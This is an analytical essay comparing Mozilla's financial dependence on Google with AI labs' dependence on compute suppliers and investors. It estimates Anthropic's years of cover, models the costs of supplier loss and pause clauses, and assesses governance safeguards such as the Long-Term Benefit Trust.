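Switching suppliers of computing power is harder than switching sources of money. Mozilla could pay its engineers with Yahoo's money as easily as with Google's, but a lab that loses chips may have to adapt software, find power and wait for a data centre. However, the lab is a paying customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all want Anthropic's business and are also customers for its models, whereas Google could replace much of Firefox's search traffic by persuading Firefox users to switch to Chrome.

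The labs spend more than most charitable funding could cover. Anthropic's computing power cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nine times Mozilla's total annual spending. An endowment could conceivably support Mozilla, but a leading lab's alternative to money from large technology companies is money from customers and other investors, who may care even less about the mission.

Growth gives the labs the bargaining power that Firefox lost. OpenAI may account for most of Microsoft's AI revenue, and driving it away would hurt Microsoft. But this advantage could fade. Anthropic told investors it expects its growth rate to decline over time, and a lab with slowing growth and long contracts would be in a position more like Mozilla's.

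The risk of delay probably weakens the labs' position most. Mozilla spent three years with an unpopular default search engine and survived. When Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026, it paid high short-term prices instead of waiting for cheaper capacity. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless its models help build their successors, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A lab that believes this can hardly turn down a supplier.

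### How long could Anthropic last?

Years of cover are harder to calculate for an AI lab than for Mozilla. Anthropic has published enough about its finances for a fair estimate, but OpenAI has not.

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh. It raised another $117.6 billion in November, before fees. If it had spent none of the earlier money by then, its reserves were about $249 billion.

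Anthropic's closest equivalent to the royalties Google pays Mozilla is the revenue it earns through cloud companies' marketplaces, which made up 48% of its total in the first half of 2026. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year and spends about $70 billion. If every marketplace dropped Claude on the same day and none of those customers bought it directly, Anthropic would have about $35 billion in annual revenue and, with spending unchanged, a shortfall of about $35 billion.

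That estimate leaves out the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has already committed to spend over about two decades. Many of the leases last only five years, so annual payments will probably be highest in the early years. If the commitments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Its costs other than computing power ran at about $20 billion a year in the second quarter, and adding them would bring total spending to about $110 billion a year.

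The table shows the results, in billions of dollars.

| Case | Reserves | Yearly spending | Remaining income | Yearly gap | Years of cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla loses Google (2024) | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic loses all marketplaces, costs unchanged | 249 | 70 | 35 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic keeps all partners, but revenue stops growing as bills rise | 249 | 110 | 68 | 42 | 5.9 |
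| Anthropic loses all marketplaces as bills rise | 249 | 110 | 35 | 75 | 3.3 |

In the last case, Anthropic is about as well covered as Mozilla, even though its reserves are 180 times as large. That case is severe, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another and would be unlikely to drop Claude together. The third row is more worrying, because it could happen without any hostile act by a partner if Anthropic simply stopped growing.

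That could happen quickly, because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign longer contracts with fixed minimums.

Mozilla could shrink more easily than Anthropic because it would mostly need to cut staff and projects, while Anthropic must still make its minimum payments. Anthropic can sell more shares, which Mozilla has chosen not to do, but investors would pay much less for those shares in a crisis.

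None of this covers the more likely danger, which is that a supplier stops delivering. Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers only for capacity they provide, so its bills would fall and its years of cover might even rise. What matters then is how long it takes to find new chips. If a supplier provides a fraction *f* of the lab's computing power, gives *n* months' notice, and the lab needs *t* months to replace it,

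computing power lost = *f* × (*t* − *n*) months of the lab's full capacity

If a supplier of 20% of a lab's computing power leaves with three months' notice, as SpaceX can at Colossus, and replacing it takes a year from the date of notice, the lab loses the equivalent of 1.8 months of its full capacity.

A lab that lost a major supplier would probably keep serving customers and cut research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. (Together these exceed the roughly $9 billion that other reports give for all its computing costs, so the research figure probably includes something else.) Revenue might hold up while the lab's next model fell behind. Mozilla's accounts would show the loss of Google within weeks, but the lab might not see the damage until a year later, when a competitor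 released a better model.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Having several partners is the most obvious protection against depending on one, but Mozilla never managed it for long. Working with several takes a lab more engineering time, reduces its bulk discounts and lets more competitors see how its business works. Even with several contracts, a lab can depend on one company in ways that are easy to miss, for example if Anthropic left Google's cloud but still needed Google's chips.

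Non-exclusive contracts let a firm add those partners, but partners are often paying for exclusivity. Microsoft would presumably have offered OpenAI less in 2019 if OpenAI had insisted on using other clouds. Mozilla's experience also suggests that the right to go elsewhere is of little use without another good offer. For Anthropic, the minimum payments matter more than exclusivity.

Mozilla's most successful safeguard was its right to leave its deal with Yahoo if Yahoo was sold. The clause let Mozilla leave the deal and got it $338 million, though Mozilla went through almost two years of litigation. A lab could use the same clause with a smaller data centre company, which another firm might well buy, but it would be nearly useless with Microsoft, Amazon or Google, because nobody is likely to buy them.

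A lab with a safety mission might do better with a right to pause its purchases if it decides to delay a model. The supplier would charge for this, because it might be left with idle servers. Let *p* be the chance that the lab pauses in a given year, and *r* the fraction of the lost income that the supplier could recover by renting the servers to someone else. To earn as much on average as it would from a firm commitment, the supplier has to multiply its price by

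(1 − *pr*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If there is a 10% chance of a pause and the supplier can recover 60% of the income, the price rises by about 4%, or $440 million on a $10 billion contract. The clause costs the supplier nothing if chips are so scarce that it can rent out everything at the same price, but that is when a lab has the least power to demand one.

Mozilla's reserves gave it time, but it cut staff in 2020 to keep them intact. A lab that keeps cash in reserve forgoes spending it on research, and it usually has to sell shares to raise that cash. Anthropic's November share sales raised an amount equal to about 8% of its value. Selling non-voting shares protects control, but the buyers still expect a return.

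*Amoral Drift* discusses kinds of borrowing that might reduce that pressure. In one, the company does not have to repay the debt if it meets its social goals. In another, lenders accept low interest, and their debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The chapter's main objection is that few people would lend on these terms, especially to a private start-up that cannot sell securities to the public. Anthropic's listing weakens the point about private start-ups. Someone would still have to judge whether the company had kept to its mission, and lenders would need a great deal of money to make a difference.

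The last safeguard is an owner with its own money, and the OpenAI Foundation falls far short of that. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, its 26% stake in OpenAI makes up most of its wealth, and the two boards largely overlap. OpenAI says the Foundation controls the business, but using that control to slow OpenAI down could wipe out much of the Foundation's endowment. The Foundation could sell some shares and invest the money elsewhere, though it would then own less of the company it is supposed to guide.

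Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids this problem because its trustees have no financial stake, but they may lack commitment as a result. *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that foundations do best when their directors think of themselves as something like owners. Anthropic's trustees served one-year terms, and two had left without being replaced when the chapter was written. According to Anthropic's lawyers, some long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. These shareholders might sue if the trustees hurt the company, but they would have little reason to if the trustees let it make money from unsafe products.

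Mozilla could probably have afforded to make the Foundation financially independent. The Foundation spent $41.2 million in 2024, which an endowment of about $820 million could have funded permanently if it earned 5% a year after inflation. Setting aside that much of the group's $1.39 billion would have left enough to cover about 1.4 years of costs instead of 3.5. The Foundation's directors could then have voted against a Google contract without risking their grants budget, but they would have had less time to find someone else to pay for Firefox.
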